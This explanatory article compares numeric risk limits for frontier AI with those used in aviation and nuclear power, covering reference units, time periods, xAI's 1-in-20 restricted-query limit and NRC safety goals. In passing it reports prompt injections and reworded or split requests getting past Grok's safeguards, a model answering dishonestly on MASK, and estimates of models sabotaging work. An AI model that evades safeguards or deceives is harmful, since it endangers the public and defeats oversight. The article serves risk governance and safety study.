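# Numeric limits on AI risk: units, time periods and totals

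## What a numeric risk limit has to specify

A numeric risk limit is a figure, fixed in advance, for how much danger an activity may create before somebody has to change or stop it. Regulators have set such limits for aircraft, nuclear power stations and rocket launches for decades. More recently, governments, researchers and AI companies have asked whether the most capable AI systems need them too. They are concerned about severe harms, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a system escaping human control. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which such risks would become intolerable. Each company could choose how to express its threshold, for example as a probability or as a description of what a model can do.

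A probability such as "1 in 10,000" is not enough to define a limit. The limit must also specify what the probability refers to, what period it covers and what it is compared with. Two people who agree on the figure but not on the rest can permit very different amounts of risk.

### Risk and capability

In safety work, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave that definition to its 166 expert participants. The simplest way to combine the two is to calculate expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of ten deaths and a 0.01% chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, though some regulators treat the larger accident as worse.

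A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen, and companies use it as a stand-in for risk. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. Companies mostly choose capability thresholds because, according to the industry body Frontier Model Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), developers can test what a model does but have little historical data from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect the outside conditions that make it more or less likely.

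### The parts of a complete limit

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) offers a template for a risk threshold: less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year. Filling in X and Y specifies a kind of harm, a size, a probability and a period, which is more than most companies have done. The template still leaves out who must stay under X% and which damage counts as theirs.

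A numeric risk limit has to specify the kind of harm it counts, such as deaths, injuries or lost money, and the amount of harm that brings the limit into play. Many regulators set two limits, one on any single person's risk of death and another on accidents that kill a group at once. A limit on group accidents is often an exceedance probability, the chance that harm is larger than a stated size, such as more than 50 deaths. An F-N curve covers every size by giving, for each number of deaths N, the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people, usually per year. A regulator can draw the limit as a line on the same chart and require the whole curve to stay below it.

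The reference unit is the thing a limit applies to, such as one request to a chatbot, one model, one deployment, one company or the whole industry. The reference period is the time over which the harm is counted, such as an hour, a year or a lifetime. A limit per hour and a limit per year can be equivalent, but converting one into the other requires an assumption about how steady the risk is.

A numeric limit also has to specify whether it applies to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with a given model and a baseline, such as a world without AI models or one where competitors' models are already on sale. Separately, the limit needs a causal rule for deciding which harms to attribute to the model. Under the "but-for" test used in law, a harm counts if it would not have happened without the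 model. A company may prefer a test of degree. Meta, for example, asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario.

A risk figure can change by orders of magnitude depending on the conditions it assumes. A conditional-on-attempt probability is the chance that an attack succeeds, given that someone tries. An unconditional probability is the chance that the harm happens in a period, including the chance that anyone tries. Suppose an attack would succeed one time in ten, and there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that someone attempts it. The conditional probability is 10%, and the unconditional probability is 0.1% per year. The figure also depends on whether it measures the risk before a company adds safeguards or the risk that remains afterwards.

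A limit must also specify whether it applies to the central estimate of the risk or to an upper bound. A central estimate is a single best figure, usually the mean or median of the estimates. An upper bound is a figure that analysts believe, with a stated level of confidence, the true risk does not exceed. If analysts put a risk at 1 in 100,000 but cannot rule out 1 in 1,000, the activity meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the central estimate but not on the upper bound.

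Last, a numeric limit has to specify which sources of risk to add together. Per-domain limits set separate maximums for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, while an aggregate limit caps their total risk.

A hypothetical limit that specifies all of this might read as follows. In any 12 months, each company must keep the probability that its models cause an attack that kills more than 100 people below 1 in 10,000, using the 95% upper bound of its estimate. The limit counts only attacks that would not have happened in a world without those models. The estimate must assume the safeguards actually in use, include the chance that anyone attempts an attack, and cover biological, chemical and cyber attacks combined. Removing any of these details would leave part of the limit open to interpretation.

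### One figure and three totals

The reference unit alone can greatly change the outcome. Suppose five developers each release four models a year under a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of causing some agreed catastrophe. Suppose also that each developer uses its full allowance, that nothing changes for 50 years, and that the chances are independent of one another.

If *p* is the allowed chance of a catastrophe and *n* is the number of times that allowance is used, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the limit applies to each model, the allowance is used 20 times a year and 1,000 times over 50 years, which makes the chance 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If it applies to each developer-year (one developer operating for one year), the allowance is used only five times a year.

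| The 1 in 10,000 applies to | Allowances a year | Industry total, one year | Industry total, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| each model | 20 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| each developer, per year | 5 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| the whole industry, per year | 1 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Everyone in this example complies with the limit, whichever reading applies. Yet over 50 years the per-model reading permits about 19 times the risk of the industry-wide one. That is a chance of nearly 1 in 10, which most people would not expect from a limit of 1 in 10,000. The per-model total also rises with the pace of releases and depends on whether an updated model counts as a new one. A limit per developer-year avoids both problems, but the total still grows whenever another developer enters the market. Only the industry-wide reading sets a fixed total, and it requires someone to divide a single allowance among competing developers.

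### The first systematic treatment for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a June 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, was the first to set out most of these choices for AI. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found only tangential earlier work on the subject. They reviewed limits in aviation, nuclear power, aerospace, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials and looked for what they had in common.

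Koessler and colleagues mainly advise companies to use risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. A company could instead apply a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of releasing a model and adding safeguards if the estimate exceeds the limit, but they do not think AI risk estimates are good enough to settle the decision. In the indirect approach, the company first sets a risk threshold. It then maps the pathways from a model's abilities to actual harm, and works out at which level of ability the risk would pass the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. The risk threshold should inform the choice of capability threshold, along with expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, but should not dictate it.

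They argue for risk thresholds partly on grounds of consistency. A company that sets capability thresholds by intuition may unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one field than in another, whereas measuring risk in expected deaths or dollars puts biological and cyber risks on the same scale. They also argue that a limit set beforehand stops a company from deciding, once it has a product to sell, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

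A company that cannot bend the limit can still skew the risk estimate it compares with the limit, especially because AI risk estimates are so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues accept this point. One of their remedies is to split an estimate among several assessors, so that, for example, one judges only the step of acquiring a pathogen and another only its release. That should make the estimate harder to steer, but it does not address the lack of data. The science was still unsettled in September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) set out an agenda of open questions after a workshop with 22 experts.

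Koessler and colleagues say that a threshold should be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers, because it then covers a smaller share of the total risk. Thresholds for shorter periods should be stricter for the same reason. They suggest that 12 months may suit AI companies because it matches the yearly business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month window would miss it. If a company released a model in January that shortened a four-year weapons project to two years, it would have nothing to report. They would also count harm anywhere in the world, since the companies sell worldwide, and might leave out indirect effects such as workers losing their jobs to AI.

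For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, some prefer to count the increase that AI causes as an absolute number rather than a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

They have no entry for the reference unit. Their sample threshold limits how far "an AI system" may raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage. This limit applies to each system separately, and they do not work out what it implies when companies release 20 systems a year. The table above suggests that this omission matters.

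They do not propose a number either. Other industries offer limited help in choosing one. Many regulators have settled on a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for an individual, but for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability varies among regulators from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. Some of this variation comes from how much extra weight each regulator gives to large disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident with ten deaths a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. A rule that held expected deaths constant would cut it only tenfold.

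### What companies have published

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, has checked how much of this the companies have written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These frameworks are the public policies in which each company describes how it handles catastrophic risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

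Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine were below 10%. None of the 12 defined a tolerance that combined severity with probability. OpenAI came fairly close on severity. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not state what probability of such a harm it would accept.

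The percentages deserve some caution because SaferAI chose a deliberately demanding benchmark and its researchers had to use judgement in scoring. They also looked only at published frameworks, so a company could have an unpublished figure. None of this affects the finding that probabilities are missing from published frameworks, which only requires checking whether each framework contains one.

Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers the newer versions, and none of the operating thresholds it describes is a probability of harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still rely mainly on verbal descriptions of what a model can do. Meta and xAI attach numbers to some thresholds, but these are test scores. xAI does specify a size of harm, more than 100 deaths or over $1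 billion in damage, but it describes the risk of that harm as "foreseeable and non-trivial", which could cover a very wide range of probabilities.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. One reader could take that to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million.

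## Limits per unit of use in aviation and in xAI's framework

A regulator can limit the risk of an activity per unit of use, such as an hour flown or a question answered, instead of per year. The best-known limit of this kind is in aviation, where a system failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour. The nearest AI equivalent came from xAI, which makes the Grok models. For a time, xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions.

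### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators got the figure by dividing up a larger one, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for aircraft manufacturers. When British regulators certified Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that 10% of these came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. To ensure that new designs did no worse, they required the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures to be at most one in 10 million per flight-hour.

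That total was hard to check because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until engineers have analysed all its systems together, as European regulators explained in *AMJ 25.1309*, their counterpart to the American guidance. The British solved this by assuming that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of faults produces it. Each of the 100 received an equal share of the total, which is one in 10 million divided by 100, or one in a billion.

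The accident rate was an estimate of how often accidents had happened, and the 10% was a rough reading of their causes. The figure of 100 failure conditions was not based on data, and the European regulators admitted that they had assumed it "arbitrarily". If the British had assumed 1,000, today's limit would be one in 10 billion, but the total risk allowed would be the same.

A yearly figure depends on how much people fly. The table assumes 50 million flight-hours a year, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic.

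| What the rate covers | Per flight-hour | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|
| All severe accidents, at the rate assumed for Concorde | 1 in 1 million | 50 |
| Catastrophes caused by aircraft systems | 1 in 10 million | 5 |
| One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | 0.05 (one every 20 years) |

The calculation behind the last row started from 50 disasters a year, so someone who copied only that row might wrongly conclude that aviation accepts one every 20 years. Anyone who borrows "one in a billion" for AI needs to state the total and how many parts they divided it into.

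The FAA says that its values are not goals or expectations for accident rates. A design that meets the limit may still not be safe enough. In general, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion also does not make a design acceptable if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. However, the FAA may accept a result up to three times higher as being "on the order of" one in a billion.

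The FAA's verbal standard for such a failure is "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the whole working life of all aircraft of a given type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 2,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 100 million hours. A single failure condition right at the limit would have about a 10% chance of ever happening, which is reasonably consistent with that standard. But 100 such conditions would cause about ten crashes. The FAA has kept the old numbers because they have produced acceptable safety in service, together with designs that can survive individual failures.

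### Average probability per flight-hour

To calculate an "average probability per flight-hour", a manufacturer works out a typical flight for the aircraft, including its length and the time spent in each phase. It then estimates the chance that the failure condition occurs on such a flight, averages that chance over many flights, and divides by the flight's length in hours.

The averaging matters because faults can stay hidden from one flight to the next. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault arises four times per million hours and mechanics look for it every 1,000 hours, so it has a 0.4% chance of being present. A catastrophe also requires another part to fail, which has a one in 10 million chance of happening per hour. On a 2.5-hour flight, the chance of both is about one in a billion, or 0.4 in a billion per hour. That is within the headline limit, but the FAA rejects the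 combination because a separate rule caps the chance of a hidden fault like this at 1 in 1,000.

The method assumes a roughly constant hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a component fails, given that it has not failed yet. The FAA therefore asks for failure rates from the middle of a component's life, after early defects have shown up and before it wears out. Manufacturers have to set replacement times where ageing would make the assumption false.

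Hours suit aviation because exposure to the danger rises with time in the air. If two airlines have equally safe aircraft and one flies ten times as much, it should expect about ten times as many accidents, but both should have about the same rate per hour. Airlines also log their hours, so anyone can convert the rate into a yearly total. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which promotes aircraft safety, argues that time of exposure is the measure that relates best to people's lives. It points out that a 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, so one fatal accident per million hours is close to one per 100-year lifetime.

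An average over a whole flight can also understate the risk in one part of it. When a failure matters only in one phase, such as landing, the FAA requires manufacturers to assess the risk under the conditions of that phase, then divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. Dividing by the full duration of a long flight would make a bad landing system look safe.

### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

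xAI (2025) included the answer limit in its August 2025 risk management framework and kept it in the version of 30 December 2025. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" before xAI could deploy it. xAI built the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and included both harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework's restricted subjects include planning a pathogen or chemical weapon, getting round controls on supplies, and certain laboratory methods. xAI reserved the right to answer restricted queries from vetted users, or when the information is easy to find elsewhere.

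The same framework set a second limit per use. Grok's rate of dishonest answers had to be below 50% on MASK, a set of questions that pressure a model to lie. Grok 4.1 answered dishonestly 49% of the time in its reasoning mode.

xAI presented these limits alongside an argument that AI differs from fields such as aerospace engineering. It said that developers cannot anticipate everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and that most use is private, so outsiders rarely see misuse to report it. Both points make it harder to work out a rate of harm. Neither prevents a company from counting requests.

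xAI (2026) dropped the 1-in-20 limit from the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. The newer document refers to "risk tiers" and to risks that xAI judges "acceptable" with a margin of safety, but gives no figures for either. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) placed that model below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses). Readers cannot check this against the published framework, which does not state where the thresholds lie.

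xAI did not make it easy to tell whether it met the old limit either. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the company had not specified whether 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong adds that xAI had not said whether it met the limit, and calls such thresholds "near-meaningless".

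xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the closest published result, a measure of how many restricted questions got past the filter that screens incoming requests. Without an attack, the filter missed well under 1 in 20 restricted questions on both biology and chemistry. It missed far more with a prompt injection, which is text written to subvert the system's instructions. The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so these figures are not quite answer rates. But they show that the unanswered question about jailbreaks could decide whether a system passed.

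The table shows that result and later ones. The last row comes from a test by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists. The test disguises dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

| System and date | Test | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 filter, November 2025 | Restricted biology questions | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 filter, November 2025 | Restricted biology questions with prompt injection | 20% |
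| Grok 4.1 filter, November 2025 | Restricted chemistry questions | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 filter, November 2025 | Restricted chemistry questions with prompt injection | 12% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Harmful requests in a chat | 0% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Malicious tasks given to an agent | 30% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | Dangerous biology and chemistry questions | 0% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | LatchBio's disguised biology tasks | 41% |

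The two rows from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) are for the same model. In the chat test, someone sends a single harmful request. In the agent test, the model receives an explicitly malicious job, such as fraud or cybercrime, and can take a series of actions to complete it. A company could report 0% or 30% depending on whether it counted a single request or a whole job as one use.

Test results for Grok 4.6 differ because the questions differed. The model had a perfect refusal rate on xAI's own questions, but xAI reports that it refused only 59.2% of LatchBio's dangerous tasks. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* still describes this as a good result by comparison, because no other model tested scored above 50% on both refusing the dangerous tasks and completing the routine ones. A model that refused everything would answer no dangerous requests, but it would be useless to biologists.

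Small changes in a test can move the results as well. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a general refusal test in which another model grades the replies to several thousand harmful requests in six languages. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of them, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports 0% for the next release. xAI later found that it had accidentally run only the English prompts for its earlier cards. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7%. The 1-in-20 limit did not apply to this broader test, but if it had, the mix of languages could have determined whether a model met it.

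### From answers to harm

If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted requests, someone who sends 20 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). This assumes the requests are independent, which is only roughly true. A model might refuse the same question every time, in which case repeating it gains nothing and the 5% is the share of questions that get through. But a determined person would reword the question, disguise its purpose or break it into innocent-looking parts, and would learn from each refusal. For that person, 64% is probably too low.

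A single answer may not be very useful, however. Suppose a weapons project needs answers to five different questions, and the model answers 5% of such requests. A person who asks each question once has about a 1 in 3 million chance of getting all five answers. A person who asks each question 20 times has about an 11% chance, even though the measured answer rate is the same.

To turn an answer rate into a yearly risk, a company needs at least two more quantities. A simple version of the calculation is:

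expected attacks per year = *N* × *a* × *q*

Here *N* is the number of restricted requests per year, *a* is the share that the model answers, and *q* is the average chance that an answer leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Most people who ask about dangerous pathogens are presumably students, researchers or curious members of the public, so *q* should be tiny. The value of *q* depends on how many of the others intend harm, whether they have the skill and equipment to act, and how much the answer helps them.

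Suppose a company allows itself a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of enabling a biological attack, and it receives a million restricted requests a year and answers 5% of them, or 50,000. To stay within its allowance, it would need *q* to be no more than 1 in 5 billion. If restricted requests grew to 10 million a year, *q* would have to fall to 1 in 50 billion, or the company would have to cut its answer rate to 0.5%.

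xAI's limit fixed *a* and left *N* and *q* open. Aviation's derivation ran the other way, starting from an accident rate and dividing it until each failure condition had a share. An answer limit could be derived like that too, but the company would first have to choose a tolerable yearly risk and estimate the other two quantities. Nothing in xAI's published frameworks shows where 1 in 20 came from. Still, an answer rate is useful for seeing whether a safeguard has improved, provided the test stays the same.

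### Looking for AI's flight-hour

The request is the easiest unit to count, but requests vary greatly in size and danger. One may be a spelling question and another the start of an agent's day of work. Counting only dangerous requests, as xAI did, helps for the same reason as the FAA's rule on flight phases. Otherwise a company could halve its apparent rate by attracting enough harmless questions to double its total requests. Someone must still decide which requests are dangerous, and disguised requests escape that classification.

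Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a convenient unit because companies already count them for billing. But harm does not scale with length, since a short answer could supply a missing step in a weapons project while a million tokens of routine code contribute nothing to one. Also, if a new model completes the same dangerous task with half as many tokens, its risk per token doubles although the danger has not changed.

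A task resembles a flight more closely because it has a purpose and an end, but tasks vary widely in size. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 averaged about 41,000 output tokens per task on one coding test, and that another test contains tasks that can take several hours and millions of tokens. A limit per task would allow the same risk for each, whatever its size. A company would also benefit from joining several small tasks into a big one.

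The agent-hour, one hour of work by one AI agent, is probably the closest equivalent to the flight-hour, at least for accidents such as an agent deleting data or sabotaging work. Exposure plausibly grows with the time an agent spends acting, and a company can log that time. However, some agents do far more work in an hour than others. In five hours, an early version of Grok 4.6 worked through 297 possible ways to speed up its own software and proposed seven changes, three of which now run in xAI's live service. An agent twice as fast would take more actions per hour and could do more damage at the same hourly accident rate.

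A limit in any of these units would also have to account for the size of the worst case. The FAA counts a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A crash can kill, at most, roughly the number of people on board plus those on the ground. A single use of an AI model might contribute to an attack that kills thousands. If nearly all uses carry no such risk and a handful carry almost all of it, the average over billions of uses doesn't describe the risk of either group.

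The people at risk also differ. Passengers accept some danger with each hour they fly in exchange for the journey, but the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model. A limit per request lets their risk rise as the company gains customers, so the yearly total matters much more to them than the risk per use.

Proving that a system meets a tiny limit per use is also harder for AI than for aircraft. Suppose a company allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year across a billion agent-hours. The allowance for each hour is one in 10 trillion, far below what a test of agents could measure directly, even before adding a margin for uncertainty. Aircraft engineers face a similar problem and avoid testing for a billion hours by multiplying the failure rates of separate components. This works only if the components fail independently, so the FAA asks manufacturers to look for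 shared causes of failure, such as a fire or a maintenance error that affects several systems.

AI safeguards often fail for the same reason. Suppose a filter misses 3% of dangerous requests and the model behind it answers 5% of those it receives. If the two failed independently, 0.15% of dangerous requests would be answered. But a request that looks like ordinary research may get past both, and an attacker will look for such requests. Until developers can measure how often safeguards fail together, a limit per agent-hour is most defensible for frequent accidents that do limited harm and can be counted, with a separate yearly limit for catastrophes.

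## Nuclear power's limits per reactor-year

Nuclear regulators usually count risk by the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. The best-known figure is a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor-year of severe damage to the reactor's core. In the United States, it is one of the safety goals that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. British regulators instead set two risk levels, with a duty to keep improving safety between them.

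### The US safety goals of 1986

Before Three Mile Island, US regulators judged plants by engineering rules and never stated how much risk they accepted, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. After the accident, a presidential commission urged the agency to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC proposed goals in 1982, began testing a revised version in 1983 and issued the final policy statement in 1986.

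Under the statement's two qualitative goals, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or below that of competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

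Many industry commenters had asked for 1%. The Commission thought 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, though it added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

How strict the objective is depends on the distance as well as the percentage. In the 1983 version, the NRC averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of the plant. People at the edge of that circle face much less radiation than those near the plant, so they lower the average. Cutting the distance to 10 miles made the area 25 times smaller and the objective stricter, while the percentage stayed at 0.1%.

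In a draft revision in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) wrote that these figures "are not limits, but goals". The NRC uses them to judge whether its rules are adequate, and in 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

The goals also leave out sabotage, because the Commission saw no basis for measuring its probability. They cover only deaths. The 2011 Fukushima accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, but it would barely count toward the early-death objective because radiation killed nobody promptly. In 2000, NRC staff considered a goal for contaminated land but decided against it because they could not predict the effects well enough.

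### From 0.1% to fixed figures

The policy statement gives only percentages, so analysts needed background rates to calculate absolute risks. They took the yearly risk of accidental death as about 5 in 10,000 and of death from cancer as about 2 in 1,000. Multiplying each by 0.1% gives 5 in 10 million a year for early death and 2 in a million a year for cancer death.

A limit defined relative to background risk changes when that risk changes. Accidents killed about 34 in every 100,000 Americans in 1992 and about 68 in 2022, mainly because of drug overdoses. Under a literal reading, the objective for early death would have doubled from 3.4 to 6.8 in 10 million, allowing reactors to become more dangerous. The cancer objective would hardly have changed, since the yearly cancer death rate was still about 1.8 in 1,000 in 2022.

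In practice, an industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 still uses the fixed figures of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. Rising overdose deaths therefore don't loosen the limit, but the first figure no longer equals 0.1% of the current accidental death rate. By that measure, it was too lenient in the 1990s and too strict in 2022. When a member of the public asked during a recent rulemaking where the two numbers came from, the NRC (2026) replied that their history was "well documented" but did not give the calculation.

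The same problem can arise with limits on how much an AI model adds to existing risk if nobody specifies the date of the comparison.

### Core damage and large releases

Even absolute figures for deaths are hard to apply to a single plant, because analysts have to model the weather, the evacuation and the health effects as well as the reactor. The NRC therefore uses working figures for two events that occur earlier in an accident. These are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

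Of these limits, the one on releases is roughly the last step of a calculation that started from 0.1%. In 1997, NRC staff used existing risk studies to work out how rare large early releases had to be to meet the early-death objective, and arrived at 1 in 100,000. Dividing the objective's 5 in 10 million by that figure gives 5%, so the objective is met as long as the average person within a mile has no more than a 5% chance of being killed by such a release.

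The core damage figure came first and had other origins. An NRC advisory committee proposed it in 1980. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, argued for the same number so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen no more than once every several decades across the expected number of reactors. The NRC adopted 1 in 10,000 for its trial period, dropped it from the final statement, then called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" in 1990. The figure is compatible with the cancer objective if core damage gives the average person within 10 miles no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer. White's *Risk Metrics* derives the figures and finds significant conservatisms in the working figures.

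The NRC tried to set a third figure, without success. Its 1986 statement suggested that a "large release" should have a frequency below 1 in a million per reactor-year, but did not define a large release. In 1990 the Commission believed that this limit was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. Three years later, after trying out definitions, the staff found that any of them would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives, and gave up.

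A plant that exceeds the working figures does not have to shut down. If its owner proposes changes to the plant, the NRC expects them to reduce the frequency or leave it unchanged.

In 2001, the Commission rejected a revised statement that would have included both working figures, so the 1986 text still stands. Estimated risks for newer designs are at least ten times lower than for existing reactors, and reactor makers set their own core damage target of 1 in 100,000. The Commission praised them for this but declined to make the target a requirement. In 2011, the NRC reaffirmed that the existing goals were sufficient for new plants.

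An optional licensing route that took effect in April 2026 relies even less on fixed numbers. It requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that the NRC finds acceptable, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. The 1986 objectives are one acceptable choice, but applicants may propose others. The NRC allows this partly because core damage has no clear meaning for some designs, such as molten salt reactors, whose fuel can be liquid in normal use. Some commenters wanted the NRC to settle on numbers, and others doubted that any applicant could develop a new metric and get it approved within a single application. In August 2026 the agency published *Draft Regulatory Guide* 1443 to explain which approaches its staff would accept.

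### Why the NRC compares means

The NRC compares the mean of its risk estimates with the goals, rather than the median or an upper bound. Suppose analysts put the median frequency of core damage at 3 in 100,000 per year and are 95% confident that it is below 3 in 10,000. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve common in such studies, the mean is about 8 in 100,000, which is within the 1 in 10,000 goal.

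The mean is higher than the median because the bad possibilities pull it up. For this reason, the advisory committee argued in 1980 that a limit on expected values already takes some account of uncertainty. An upper bound takes more account of it, but when analysts add a cautious margin at each step, their final figure is hard to compare with anyone else's. The trade group argued that a limit designed for means should be higher if people apply it to conservative estimates. Unlike medians and upper bounds, means can be added, so the expected number of accidents in a country is the sum of the means for its reactors.

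The Commission accepted that using a mean does not remove the need to understand its uncertainty, especially where there is little experience of severe accidents.

The NRC also avoids relying on one calculation. Its advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that core damage was much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. It therefore wanted a separate limit on the chance of a large release once fuel had melted. For new designs in the 1990s, the NRC limited the chance of containment failure after core damage to no more than 1 in 10.

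### Britain's two lines

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its scheme for nuclear power stations in 1988. Under the scheme, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting every safety improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

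Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of being killed by it, which is well below the upper limit. An improvement that halves the risk would prevent 0.005 expected deaths a year, or 0.2 over 40 years. If the regulator values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator would have to make the improvement if it cost £400,000, and probably even if it cost £600,000, because it can refuse only when the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

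Under a single limit, an operator can stop reducing risk once it meets the limit. The 1982 draft of the US goals also included a duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably achievable, but in 1983 the NRC removed it and stopped requiring cost-benefit analysis for plants that met the objectives. The NRC has kept an "as low as reasonably achievable" rule for radiation doses, but *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it now proposes to drop that rule too.

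| Figure | What it counts | Yearly probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US early death | Average person within 1 mile | 5 in 10 million | Goal |
| US cancer death | Average person within 10 miles | 2 in a million | Goal |
| US core damage | Each reactor | 1 in 10,000 | Working benchmark |
| US large early release | Each reactor | 1 in 100,000 | Working benchmark |
| UK upper line | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
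| UK lower line | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this |

The two "1 in 10,000" figures in the table measure different risks. The US figure is for core damage, which may harm nobody outside the plant, as at Three Mile Island, and the British figure is for the death of a particular person. The British upper line allows 200 times the risk of early death that the US goal does, but it is the most that regulators will tolerate, while the US goal is a level to aim for. The British lower line is a fairer comparison, and it lies between the two US health figures.

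### One person's risk and everyone's

All the death figures in the table describe individual risk, which is the chance that one person dies. Societal risk depends on how many people die. If two plants both exactly meet the US cancer objective, but 1,000 people live within 10 miles of the first and 100,000 within 10 miles of the second, the first would cause 0.002 expected deaths a year among those people and the second 0.2.

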